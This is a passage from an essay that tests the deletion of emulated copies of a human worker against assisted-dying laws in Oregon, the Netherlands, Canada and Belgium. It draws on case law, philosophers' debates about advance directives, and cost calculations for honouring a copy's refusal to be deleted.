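After a doctor approves a patient's request, Oregon's rules still leave the final decision to her. She can collect the drugs and never take them. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) shows how often something like this happens.

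| People who received a prescription in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drugs and died | 358 | 56% |
| Didn't take them and died of other causes | 100 | 16% |
| Outcome unknown by late January 2026 | 179 | 28% |

When the remaining reports come in, the share who never took the drugs will be between 16% and 44%. Since the law took effect, 5,520 people have received prescriptions, and 3,691 of them (67%) have died from the drugs.

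A third of approved patients have not taken the drugs, but not all of them changed their minds. Some died first or became too ill to swallow. Others probably never meant to use the drugs unless things became much worse, and a few who received them recently are still alive and may yet take them. The figures don't separate these groups. All of these patients would have fared differently if approval had been final and a doctor had come on an agreed date. One patient who died in 2025 had made a first request 2,529 days earlier, or almost seven years.

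In Oregon, the patient stays alive unless she acts to end her life, whereas in Mara's case the firm deletes the copy at 19:01 unless something stops it. An employer who wanted to follow Oregon's arrangement would give the copy a control that erases it, keep its hardware running and leave it alone.

This would severely test the firm's claim that its copies are willing, and it might be too expensive to carry out. If 16% of one-hour copies never used the control, and the firm owed each of them the fifty years of experience in the earlier example, it would owe about 70,000 machine-hours for each hour of work. There is no particular reason to expect the same percentage from copies, which would decide within minutes and could not die of an illness first. Still, people in Oregon who have asked repeatedly for the means to die, under close supervision, often don't use them. A firm therefore shouldn't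 assume that a copy that agreed in advance to be deleted would later delete itself.

### Mara's copy, requirement by requirement

Suppose the copy counts as a person under a law that combines the Oregon, Dutch and Canadian requirements, and that the firm carries out its original plan without asking the copy anything.

| Requirement | Mara's copy under the original plan | What the firm could change |
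|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Meets it | No change needed |
| Information | Probably meets it | Tell the copy what alternatives exist and whether anything has happened to Mara |
| Voluntariness | Doubtful, since the firm controls the copy's hardware and Mara's income | Fund the copy's continued life beforehand and attach no penalty to refusing |
| Enduring request | Fails if only the copy's own ten hours count | Give Mara longer to decide, or the copy longer to live |
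| Independence from those who gain | Fails, because the firm benefits, decides and carries out the deletion | Bring in an outside assessor |
| Medical grounds | Fails | Nothing |
| No reasonable alternative | Usually fails | Nothing, unless the alternatives really are out of reach |
| Final consent | Fails, because nobody asks | Ask the copy just before the deletion |

The copy meets the capacity requirement more easily than patients often do. An Oregon patient may be in pain, frightened and on strong medication, and her doctor has to judge whether she can still weigh the decision. The copy is a healthy lawyer at the end of a working day. Although it is ten hours old and the law requires eighteen years, it satisfies the purpose of the age limit, which is to exclude immature people, because it has Mara's maturity. Its capacity would be in doubt only if someone had tampered with its mind. If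 the firm had edited out Mara's fear of deletion, a Dutch doctor might well ask whether the request was voluntary in the internal sense, much as if it came from a disorder.

The copy also knows exactly when and how it will end and that the process won't hurt, which no doctor can tell a patient with the same confidence. But it may not know whether the firm would pay for it to continue, since Mara may never have asked. Under Oregon's rules, a decision is informed only if the doctor has explained the feasible alternatives, and the copy can't consider an alternative nobody has mentioned.

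If the copy is a new person, Mara's agreement would not satisfy the Dutch rule that patients must ask for euthanasia themselves, just as a parent's request on behalf of a grown child would not.

Canadian law requires the patient's express consent immediately before an assisted death, though some people whose death is foreseeable can waive this. Oregon's law achieves much the same by having patients take the medication themselves. The firm fails this requirement only because it doesn't ask the copy for consent just before deletion, so this is the easiest failure in the table to correct.

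### A fifteen-day wait in a ten-hour life

A waiting period gives a bad mood time to pass and gives other people time to notice that something is wrong. If a copy asked for deletion as soon as it woke, and the law required it to live through the whole wait in its own time, the firm would have to keep it running for far longer than the task takes.

| Minimum wait | In the copy's own hours | A ten-hour copy would run for | A one-hour copy would run for |
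|---|---|---|---|
| Two days, as in France | 48 | 4.8 times its task | 48 times |
| Fifteen days, as in Oregon | 360 | 36 times | 360 times |
| Ninety days, as on Canada's track 2 | 2,160 | 216 times | 2,160 times |

Canada's longest wait would be the relevant one there, because the copy has no illness and so no foreseeable natural death.

A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience fifteen days in about 22 minutes, so it would not keep the client waiting. The firm would still have to pay for the computing. It could recover some of that cost by giving the copy more contracts to review, but by then the firm would have lost the advantage of a fresh worker.

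Counting the waiting period by the calendar would be easier to satisfy and would protect the copy less. The firm could pause the copy for fifteen days and then delete it, giving it no more chance to reflect than if it had been deleted at once. If the firm instead ran the copy at a thousand times human speed for fifteen calendar days, the copy would live through 41 years. The copy's own time is therefore the better measure of reflection. A regulator would also need to set some minimum by the clock, because at that speed fifteen days of the copy's time would pass in 22 minutes, and an outside inspector or a worried friend can't do much in 22 minutes.

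A firm might try to use Oregon's exception to the waiting period. The Act doesn't make a patient wait fifteen days if she will die within ten, and the copy is due to end within ten hours. But the patient will die soon whatever anyone does, so making her wait would only deprive her of the choice, whereas the copy will end soon only because the firm plans to delete it. Exemptions are common in Oregon, where 193 of 637 recipients had one in 2025, and a rule that exempted copies facing imminent deletion would exempt all short-lived copies.

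It would be much easier to count the waiting period before copying. Mara could ask on the first of the month, think about it, and ask again on the sixteenth, and the firm would copy her that morning. The copy would remember all of it. If the wait is meant to show that the wish fits a person's settled character, Mara's wait would show this about as well as the copy's own.

Patients, however, can't count time from before their illness toward the waiting period. A healthy woman may have said for thirty years that she would want an assisted death. If she then falls ill, her fifteen days still begin with a request to her doctor, and she can make the written request only after two doctors have found that she is dying. Her earlier opinion is useful evidence, but she formed it when death seemed remote, and many people feel differently after a diagnosis. Mara's fortnight resembles those thirty years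 if she spends it expecting to be the one who goes home. It is closer to the time after a diagnosis if she thinks of the deletion as part of her own future, as Greaves would advise. The firm can't tell from two dated signatures which she did.

A compromise could follow the French procedure, in which most of the deliberation comes first and the person confirms her decision after a short further delay. Mara would do the long deliberation, and the copy would confirm the decision after the short delay. Keeping a ten-hour copy running for even two days would multiply its cost nearly fivefold, so an employer would press for a delay of an hour or two. It is hard to say how long would be enough, but an hour that gives the copy ample time to read a warning still wouldn't let her find out whether she'll feel the same the next day.

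### Who checks the request

Mara's firm gets the review, saves the hardware and performs the deletion. Each of the laws tries to prevent this combination. In Oregon, one of the two witnesses must have no stake in the patient's estate and no job at the facility that treats her. Canadian practitioners may not take part if they expect to benefit from the death beyond their normal pay. In the Netherlands, the independent doctor must have no family or business tie to the first doctor, and must not be a friend of the patient or involved in her treatment.

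The Dutch committees have recently become stricter about privacy. During 2025 they noticed that independent doctors often failed to speak with the patient alone. In one case the doctor who was going to end the patient's life sat in on the conversation, and the committee found that this doctor had broken the rules. Marie-José Burger, an ethicist on one of the committees, says in the RTE's report that a glance from a relative or the patient's doctor can be enough to stop the patient speaking freely. The patient may believe that her death would be best for everyone, or may not want to go back on her choice.

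Both worries apply to a copy that remembers giving its word. A suitable assessor would therefore need to speak with the copy over a channel that neither the firm nor Mara could monitor, and the firm would have to tell the copy that it was private.

A twenty-minute interview takes forty minutes of working time, counting the assessor's. That adds about 7% to the cost of a ten-hour copy and about 67% to the cost of a one-hour copy. A firm would be tempted to save money by using task copies as assessors. But somebody would then have to assess their deletions too, and an emulation that works under the same agreement is hardly independent of the practice it is judging.

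Another difficulty is keeping the assessments of copies from one snapshot independent, and Dutch practice offers a small precedent. In 2025, sixty pairs of people, probably mostly couples, died together by euthanasia. One doctor may end both lives, but a different independent doctor has to see each person, so that the judgement on one doesn't influence the judgement on the other. A firm that followed this rule strictly for ten thousand copies would need ten thousand assessors. A looser rule might let one assessor see a few dozen. But an assessor who has heard the same calm answer from forty copies will probably not listen very closely to the forty-first, even if that copy has spent its day looking at photographs of a massacre.

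An assessment also goes out of date. If much time passes between the independent doctor's visit and the euthanasia, the doctor performing it may have to consult again. An assessor who interviewed Mara before the firm took its snapshot would have learned little about a copy that wakes two years later and does a different job.

A firm could improve on the Dutch system by reviewing each case before the deletion is final. Dutch committees review cases after the patient has died, so they can't reverse a death even if they find fault with the doctor. The firm could archive every copy until a reviewer had read the record, which takes the Dutch committees 37 days on average, and erase it only if the reviewer was satisfied. If not, the firm could restart the copy the same day.

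### Medical grounds and reasonable alternatives

Whatever the procedure, the copy has no disease, isn't in decline and, if the firm has treated it decently, isn't suffering.

A task copy wouldn't meet Oregon's requirement of a disease that will cause the death, because a deadline set by the firm isn't a disease. The firm might point out that the copy will certainly be dead within six months, which is a far more reliable prognosis than a doctor's. Zubir Ahmed, a cancer surgeon and member of parliament, told the Commons in September that he was wrong about half the time when asked whether a patient had six months left.

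Dutch law comes closest to supporting the firm's position because it allows a death that might be decades early, but it requires a medical reason. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had helped Edward Brongersma, an 86-year-old former senator, to die. Brongersma had no serious illness but was tired of life. The court held that a patient's suffering must come mainly from a recognized medical condition. A task copy that isn't tired of life has a weaker claim than Brongersma had.

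A Dutch doctor decides whether a patient has a reasonable alternative by considering how much a treatment would improve her condition and how hard it would be on her. A patient may refuse chemotherapy because the side effects would outweigh the benefit, and there may then be no reasonable alternative. For the copy, the obvious alternatives to deletion are further work, retirement and an archive with a funded restart. These would place very little burden on the copy. The burden would fall on the firm or Mara, and the Dutch criteria do not allow a doctor to call a treatment unreasonable because it is expensive for the patient's employer.

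The copy would pass a weaker test. Under Oregon's, it would only need to be told about the alternatives. Under Canada's track 2, it would also need to have considered them seriously before turning them down. The firm could fairly argue that a copy that declines a real offer of fifty years doesn't need a better option. This is a good argument when the offer is genuine, but in an economy at subsistence wages nobody can afford to make it, so the copy would be choosing deletion because there was no money for anything else. Anyone who is uneasy when a disabled patient asks to die because she can't get suitable housing should be uneasy about this too.

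### Whether the comparison is fair

A defender of task copies may well object that the test is unfair. Assisted dying laws deal with people who want to escape suffering or who are about to die anyway. The copy ends for other people's benefit, so it fails every condition that mentions illness.

The complaint is correct about the purpose of the laws, but it doesn't obviously help the firm. In 2025 the Dutch committees received thirty reports that mentioned organ or tissue donation after euthanasia. So the law does allow other people to benefit from an assisted death, sometimes enormously, but only if the patient first meets all the criteria. If a healthy woman of forty asked a Dutch doctor to end her life so that five strangers could have her organs, the doctor would have to refuse because she isn't suffering. That would be true even if she were lucid, well informed and under no pressure, and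 had been asking for a year. Few people would call that a gap in the law, even though saving five lives is a much greater benefit than the processor that the copy's death would free.

The defender can reply that real patients also die partly for the sake of others. Oregon's doctors report the concerns behind each request, and for 159 of the 400 people who died in 2025, these included being a burden on family, friends or carers. If a wish to spare others doesn't invalidate a patient's request, it shouldn't invalidate the copy's. That seems right, because a generous motive doesn't show that someone is being coerced. But each of those 159 people was already dying, and the wish to spare others wasn't what made them eligible. These cases are also among those that most worry opponents of assisted dying, so they are a poor basis for a practice carried out entirely for the benefit of others.

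A better reply starts from why the medical conditions exist. Ordinary death takes everything a person has, so a society that lets doctors cause it will want to be sure that the patient isn't throwing away a future worth having. The conditions therefore limit the loss. An Oregon patient usually gives up no more than about six months of life, and a Dutch patient may give up years, but only years of suffering that she finds unbearable. On the forgetting view, the copy gives up only ten hours of memories, which is a smaller loss than any patient's, so a condition designed to limit losses is unnecessary.

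On this view, sedation would be a fairer comparison. Before some minor procedures, doctors give a drug that leaves the patient awake enough to follow instructions but unable to remember the procedure afterwards. She signs an ordinary consent form and does not have to be terminally ill, find two witnesses or wait fifteen days.

This reply succeeds if the forgetting view is true, because then nothing comparable to a death takes place and the standard for an assisted death doesn't apply. It doesn't show that the copy's death would meet that standard, so it gives anyone who thinks the copy is a person with fifty years to lose no independent reason to accept the deletion.

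A legislator who is unsure could weigh both possibilities. Suppose she is 90% confident that the copy loses only ten hours, and puts the other 10% on it losing fifty good years. The expected loss is then about five years, ten times what Oregon lets a dying patient give up. She would need to be 99% confident to bring it down to six months, which is hard to justify given how philosophers have answered surveys on related questions. Even then, the comparison would favor the firm, because a dying patient's last six months are usually much worse than the copy's next six would be.

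Whether a copy's deletion is a death doesn't seem to be a question the copy can settle for itself. The defender might compare the copy to a Dutch patient, who decides for herself what she finds unbearable. But under Dutch law the doctor must also be convinced of her suffering, and whether she has any hope of recovery is a medical question. Whether anything of the copy survives deletion seems closer to the question about recovery, because a copy could sincerely believe it will survive and be wrong. The copy's opinion surely still matters, as it does when the firm asks why it is willing.

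The complaint about fairness also doesn't apply to the conditions unrelated to illness. If anything, Mara's firm needs an independent check more than a doctor does, because it saves money on every copy that agrees to be deleted, while a doctor earns about the same whether the patient lives or dies.

Sedation is the comparison most favourable to the firm, but it leads to a similar result. A patient who has signed the consent form can still change her mind while the doctor is preparing the drug. The doctor must then stop, even though the patient would lose only her memory of an afternoon.

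## When the copy changes its mind, and the law on advance requests

Suppose at 19:00 the copy sends in its notes and tells the firm it wants to live. It remembers agreeing at 9:00, it is calm, and it can explain why it has changed its mind. Mara's agreement and the copy's refusal may both be sensible, but the firm has her agreement on file and now has to decide which answer to follow.

Doctors face the closest existing problem when a patient has asked in advance for an assisted death and then develops dementia. By the time her request applies, she may seem content or even say she doesn't want to die. Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier or the later person should prevail, and several legal systems have rules for such cases.

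### Dworkin's case for the person who signed

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following the earlier person's wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed reading, although she seemed to skip around her book at random, and a medical student who used to visit her thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia, or even asking to be killed.

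Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences such as a good meal, from *critical interests*, which are interests in living a life that is good by one's own standards. Critical interests might include raising children well or dying in a way that fits how one has lived. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form a view about what makes her life good as a whole. Her only views on that date from before her illness, so Dworkin thought that following the document would serve her critical interests.

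He made a similar argument about autonomy. He thought we let people make their own choices so that they can shape their lives according to their own character and values. Margo has lost that ability, so in his view the last decision she made while she had it remains in force. Dworkin allowed that we might have other reasons not to kill a woman who plainly enjoys her life, but he didn't think respect for her autonomy was one of them.

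His argument doesn't help the firm. He thinks an earlier decision stands because nobody with the necessary ability has made a new one. But the copy has just made one, and it can judge what would make its life good as well as Mara can. If she thought at 9:00 that a good life meant keeping her word to the firm, the copy may agree and still conclude that some promises aren't worth dying for.

### Dresser's case for the patient who is there now

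Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied to Dworkin in "Dworkin on Dementia: Elegant Theory, Questionable Policy" (1995). She doubted that most people plan their lives as a coherent whole, since many take things as they come and revise their priorities when circumstances change. She also thought that people who sign advance directives often know little about dementia, and may imagine it as worse than it turns out to be for them. A doctor would check that a patient understands an operation before agreeing to it, but nobody has to check that people understand the directive they are signing. By the time they could learn what dementia is like for them, they can no longer change the directive.

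Dresser therefore wanted doctors to give more weight to the patient's present interests. If Margo is happy and an ordinary course of antibiotics would keep her alive, Dresser thought doctors should treat her.

Dresser's complaint about information applies to Mara too, though less strongly. Mara can read the whole schedule in advance, and she knows what a working day is like, but at 9:00 she can't know how she would feel with an hour left. Dresser would also ask what the copy stands to gain from continuing. If the copy could have fifty good years, it clearly stands to gain a lot. Even someone who thinks the copy would lose only ten hours of memories has to admit that continuing is better for it than ending.

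Dworkin and Dresser disagree about patients who still have interests but can no longer make decisions about their lives as a whole. The copy has interests and can make such decisions, so both would probably favour letting it live.

### Buchanan on whether the patient is someone else

The philosopher Allen Buchanan considered a more radical objection in "Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem" (1988). Dementia may destroy so much of someone's memory and character that the patient is a different person from the one who signed the directive. In that case, the signer had no more right to decide the patient's fate than to decide a neighbour's.

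Buchanan gave two answers. First, he argued that remaining the same person should require only a low degree of psychological continuity, because a high threshold would disrupt contracts, promises and much else that depends on people still being themselves years later. Second, he thought that a patient whose brain damage leaves them below even a low threshold would almost certainly have lost the capacities that make anyone a person. In that case, there is no second person for the directive to wrong, and the signer's authority over the patient resembles her authority over her property after her death.

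The copy easily passes a low threshold, and if that makes it the same person as Mara, it may withdraw her agreement. If it is someone else, Buchanan's second answer does not help the firm, because that answer applies to patients who have lost the capacities of a person, and the copy is a healthy lawyer. The objection he could answer for dementia therefore remains serious for task copies.

Buchanan also thought an advance directive has less authority than a decision about the present, even when the same person makes both. New treatments may appear, and a patient's interests may change in ways she couldn't have predicted. Advance directives also face fewer informal checks. If a patient refuses treatment today, her doctor and family will question her and perhaps argue, but they are less likely to do so when she fills in a form about an illness she may never have.

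Ten hours leaves little time for new treatments or new interests to emerge, unless the firm starts the copy from an old snapshot. The lack of checks on the decision is a bigger concern. Mara's friends would surely argue with her if she planned to die at 19:01, but if they expect to see her at dinner that evening, they may see nothing to discuss.

### The Dutch dementia case

Dutch law allows a written request for euthanasia to replace an oral one. If a patient aged 16 or older can no longer express her will, a doctor may carry out a request she wrote while she could still reasonably judge her own interests (provision given in English in Buijsen, 2022, *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*). The usual criteria of due care apply "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes.

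The first doctor charged after the Dutch euthanasia law took effect in 2002 was a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague. In 2016 she had ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. The woman's mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman was determined to avoid the same fate. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat competent. In January 2015 she changed this to say she wanted it when she considered the time right. Over the following year she often said at home that she wanted to die, but always added "but not now".

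After she moved to the nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the written request. The geriatrician asked the woman several times whether she wanted to die, and she sometimes answered that things hadn't got that bad yet. On the day of the injection, the geriatrician secretly put a sedative in her coffee so that she couldn't resist. The woman drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip. She woke during the injection and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician finished.

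The regional review committee found that the doctor had broken the rules. It thought the two versions of the request conflicted, and that she should have stopped once the family had to hold the patient down. Prosecutors charged her with unlawfully ending a life on request or, alternatively, murder, but asked the court not to punish her. They argued that a doctor must check a written request for as long as the patient can still say coherently whether she wants to live or die.

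The district court disagreed and acquitted the doctor of murder in September 2019. It held that she had no duty to ask a patient who could no longer decide, because people write advance requests for exactly that situation. The case then went to the Supreme Court "in the interest of the law", which meant that the court would clarify the law without any further consequences for the doctor (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the euthanasia act*).

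On 21 April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. According to its English summary (Dutch Supreme Court, 2020), a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request specifically covers that situation. The doctor may interpret the request in the light of the patient's intentions as well as its wording. The patient's suffering must still be unbearable, as in other cases, and the doctor has reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one. If the patient may behave unpredictably, the doctor may give her medication beforehand. But the doctor may not go ahead if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition doesn't match the one she had in mind.

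Buijsen thinks the ruling is badly flawed. He argues that only a deeply comatose patient is literally unable to express her will, whereas the geriatrician had said she would have gone ahead even if her patient had told her not to. He also criticizes the court for relying on twenty-year-old parliamentary documents and never mentioning the patient's fundamental rights, such as the right to life.

The RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026) explains how the review committees now deal with signs that a patient doesn't want to die. If the signs appear while she can still express her will about euthanasia, the doctor may treat them as withdrawing or changing the request, and euthanasia can't take place. If they appear after she has lost that ability, they don't count as a withdrawal, but they may show that the situation she foresaw hasn't arisen. The doctor has no duty to ask whether such a patient currently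 wants to live, but must be convinced that she is suffering unbearably at the time, not just that she has reached the state she described.

Dutch doctors rarely use this power. They reported the deaths of 499 dementia patients in 2025, and the RTE counts 492 of them as still able to decide about euthanasia for themselves. That year the RTE judged eleven cases in which a written request had replaced an oral one for a patient with advanced dementia.

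The Hague case is probably the closest any of these legal systems has come to letting an earlier request override a later "no". Mara's firm couldn't rely on it, because a copy that is comfortable and can decide for itself differs from the patient in both respects that mattered to the courts. They discounted what she said because they accepted that her dementia had left her unable to decide about euthanasia, and they also required present suffering.

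### Canada, Quebec and Belgium

Canada created its waiver of final consent in 2021 for a narrower purpose. The Department of Justice Canada gives the example of Audrey Parker, who had terminal cancer and approval for an assisted death. She risked losing the capacity to consent before the date she wanted, so she arranged to die earlier.

Under Canada's *Criminal Code*, someone in her position can now make a written arrangement with her practitioner that names a day for her death. She must already meet all the other conditions, her natural death must be reasonably foreseeable, and the practitioner must have warned her that she might lose capacity. If she loses capacity, the practitioner may end her life on or before that day without asking her again.

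She can still stop it by showing, through words, sounds or gestures, that she refuses or resists. The practitioner then may not go ahead, and nobody can rely on that advance consent again. Involuntary responses to contact don't count. The CMPA, an association that advises and defends Canadian doctors, notes that the law doesn't define which words, sounds or gestures are enough. Under this law, a practitioner treating the patient in The Hague would have had to decide whether she drew back from the needle by reflex. Her attempt to sit up would have been harder to dismiss as involuntary, and secretly sedating a patient so that she can't resist would defeat the purpose of the rule.

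Canada therefore gives the later "no" more weight than the Netherlands does. In Canada, a patient can cancel the arrangement she made without understanding it or giving a reason.

Unlike the rest of Canada, Quebec has allowed advance requests since October 2024. People with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity can ask for an assisted death to take place after they can no longer consent. According to the preamble to a Senate bill, the federal Criminal Code has no equivalent. Quebec's Commission sur les soins de fin de vie counted 6,268 people who had an assisted death between April 2024 and March 2025. That total covers all assisted deaths, and advance requests were available for only the last five months of the period.

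Belgium's 2002 law is much narrower. It lets a doctor act on an advance declaration only if the patient is irreversibly unconscious, so someone who is awake but has severe dementia doesn't qualify. A patient who will never wake up can't change her mind, so the problem of a later refusal hardly arises. The Federale Controle- en Evaluatiecommissie Euthanasie, which reviews Belgian euthanasia cases, recorded 4,486 in 2025, and only six relied on an advance declaration.

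### No law lets an earlier request override a capable refusal

In all four places, an earlier request applies only when the patient can no longer decide. A patient who can still decide may refuse, whatever she has signed. The waiver form from Nova Scotia Health (2025) states that patients may withdraw at any time while they have capacity.

Mara's copy can read a contract, follow an argument and explain why it wants to live. Its refusal would therefore decide the outcome under any of these laws, and Mara's agreement would never take effect.

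The firm might try to get round this by pausing the copy at 18:59, before it can say anything. It could then claim that the copy, unable to decide or refuse, resembles the unconscious patient in Belgium. But that patient will never wake up, while the firm can restart the copy in a moment. The firm would also have caused the incapacity itself, and a doctor couldn't anaesthetize a healthy patient and then claim that she had lost capacity.

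More troublingly, the firm could start the copy with part of Mara's mind missing. The copy might then be able to review contracts but not to think about its own future, so it would never have the capacity to withdraw. None of these laws was written for a case in which the firm causes the incapacity for its own convenience. Even then, a rule like Canada's would protect the copy if it showed any resistance, and Dutch law would require that it be suffering.

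An advance request would make more sense for a copy that suffers an accident. Suppose a hardware fault at hour six leaves the copy confused and distressed, and nobody can repair it. Mara might have written beforehand that the firm should delete a copy in that state. The comparison with dementia fits this case, and Dworkin's argument gives her instructions real weight. But they would apply to a damaged copy, which is different from agreeing to delete every healthy copy at the end of the working day.

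### Ulysses contracts

The best argument for binding the copy anyway comes from psychiatry. In what psychiatrists and ethicists call a *Ulysses contract*, a patient asks others to overrule her later objections. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be released. Similarly, a woman with bipolar disorder may know that during a manic episode she'll feel wonderful, spend her savings and refuse treatment. While she is well, she can ask her doctors to admit and treat her next time, even if she protests.

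Mara could say something similar. She has thought about deletion for weeks and believes a copy's ending is like forgetting a day. She also knows she is easily frightened and expects the copy to panic in its last hour. She therefore asks the firm to follow her considered judgement instead of the copy's fear. If nobody may honour this request, she can't make a commitment that others will rely on and may lose work she wants. Ignoring the request also seems disrespectful, since it treats her as unable to foresee her own weaknesses.

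This is a serious argument, but a Ulysses contract normally applies only when illness has impaired the patient's judgement. The doctors must establish that she is manic, and if she refuses treatment while she is well, her refusal stands. Otherwise the contract would let one of her decisions override another.

Fear of death isn't enough to show impairment. Assisted dying laws rely on the judgement of patients who are close to death and often afraid of it. If being close to death made people incapable of deciding, none of those patients could consent. Disagreeing with Parfit doesn't make someone incapable of deciding either, so the firm couldn't show impairment by arguing that the copy is making a philosophical mistake by underestimating how much of it will continue in Mara.

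The contract also protects the person it binds. When the manic episode is over, the patient still has her savings and can tell her doctors whether they did the right thing. Ulysses also sailed on after his crew untied him. Mara may be glad that the firm kept to the agreement, but the firm ignored the copy's objections, not hers, and the copy can't approve afterwards because it has been deleted.

Sometimes the copy's judgement may really be impaired. After ten hours of reading penalty clauses, it might be exhausted or too panicked to follow what anyone tells it. A psychiatrist treats a temporarily impaired patient and then lets her decide. The firm could do the same by letting the copy sleep for eight hours and asking again, which would take 18 machine-hours instead of ten. If the copy still refuses, impairment is no longer a reason to overrule it. A Ulysses contract could therefore justify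 delaying an answer, or keeping the copy from doing something reckless while it recovers, but not deleting it.

### What honouring refusals would cost

Suppose every firm has to keep running any copy that refuses. Let *t* be the machine-hours a task takes, *r* the share of copies that refuse, and *s* the machine-hours of support the firm owes each of them. The firm then uses an average of *t* + *r* × *s* machine-hours per task. The table gives this average for a one-hour task, depending on how long the firm has to support a copy before it can pay for its own hardware.

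| Support for each copy that refuses | Machine-hours per task if 1% refuse | If 20% refuse |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.24 | 5.8 |
| One year | 88.6 | 1,753 |
| Fifty years | 4,381 | 87,601 |

On the earlier invented figures, an hour of peak work takes 2.5 machine-hours with one of Hanson's workaholics and 5 with an ordinary worker. If the firm owes each copy that refuses only a day's support, short-lived copies still use much less machine time than either worker when 1% refuse, but more than both when 20% do. If it owes fifty years' support, the copies use less than a workaholic only if fewer than about one in 292,000 refuse. Longer tasks reduce the machine time needed per hour of work, since a ten-hour task like Mara's spreads the same support over ten times as much work.

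The bottom row assumes that a copy never works again after refusing, but the copy is a skilled lawyer and could presumably earn something. How much of its rent it could pay depends on what other firms do. If they still delete copies without asking, they can afford high rents, and a workaholic copy would cover only 40% of its own rent. If 1% of copies refuse, the firm would have to pay the other 60%, which averages 2,628 machine-hours per task over fifty years.

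If the rule applied to every firm, rents would be lower. If one of a hundred one-hour copies refused and then worked like Hanson's workaholics for fifty years, it would do about 175,000 hours of peak work, compared with 99 hours from all the others. Copies that had refused would soon be doing nearly all the work, and rents would settle close to what those copies could pay. An hour of peak work would then take about 2.5 machine-hours, whether 1% or 20% refused. Honouring refusals would use up almost all the machine time that deletion saved, but the work would take no more machine time than if firms employed workaholics whom nobody deletes.

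Shulman's proposal would work better if firms tested each snapshot first, since refusals probably cluster in certain snapshots. Suppose that one snapshot in a hundred produces copies that refuse. The firm starts ten thousand copies from each of the other 99 and drops the hundredth after its first copy refuses. It then has one refusal in about 990,000 tasks. Even if it supports that copy for fifty years, it uses an average of only 1.44 machine-hours per task and keeps most of the saving. The firm would also have a strong financial reason to look for people whose copies never refuse, or to train copies not to refuse.
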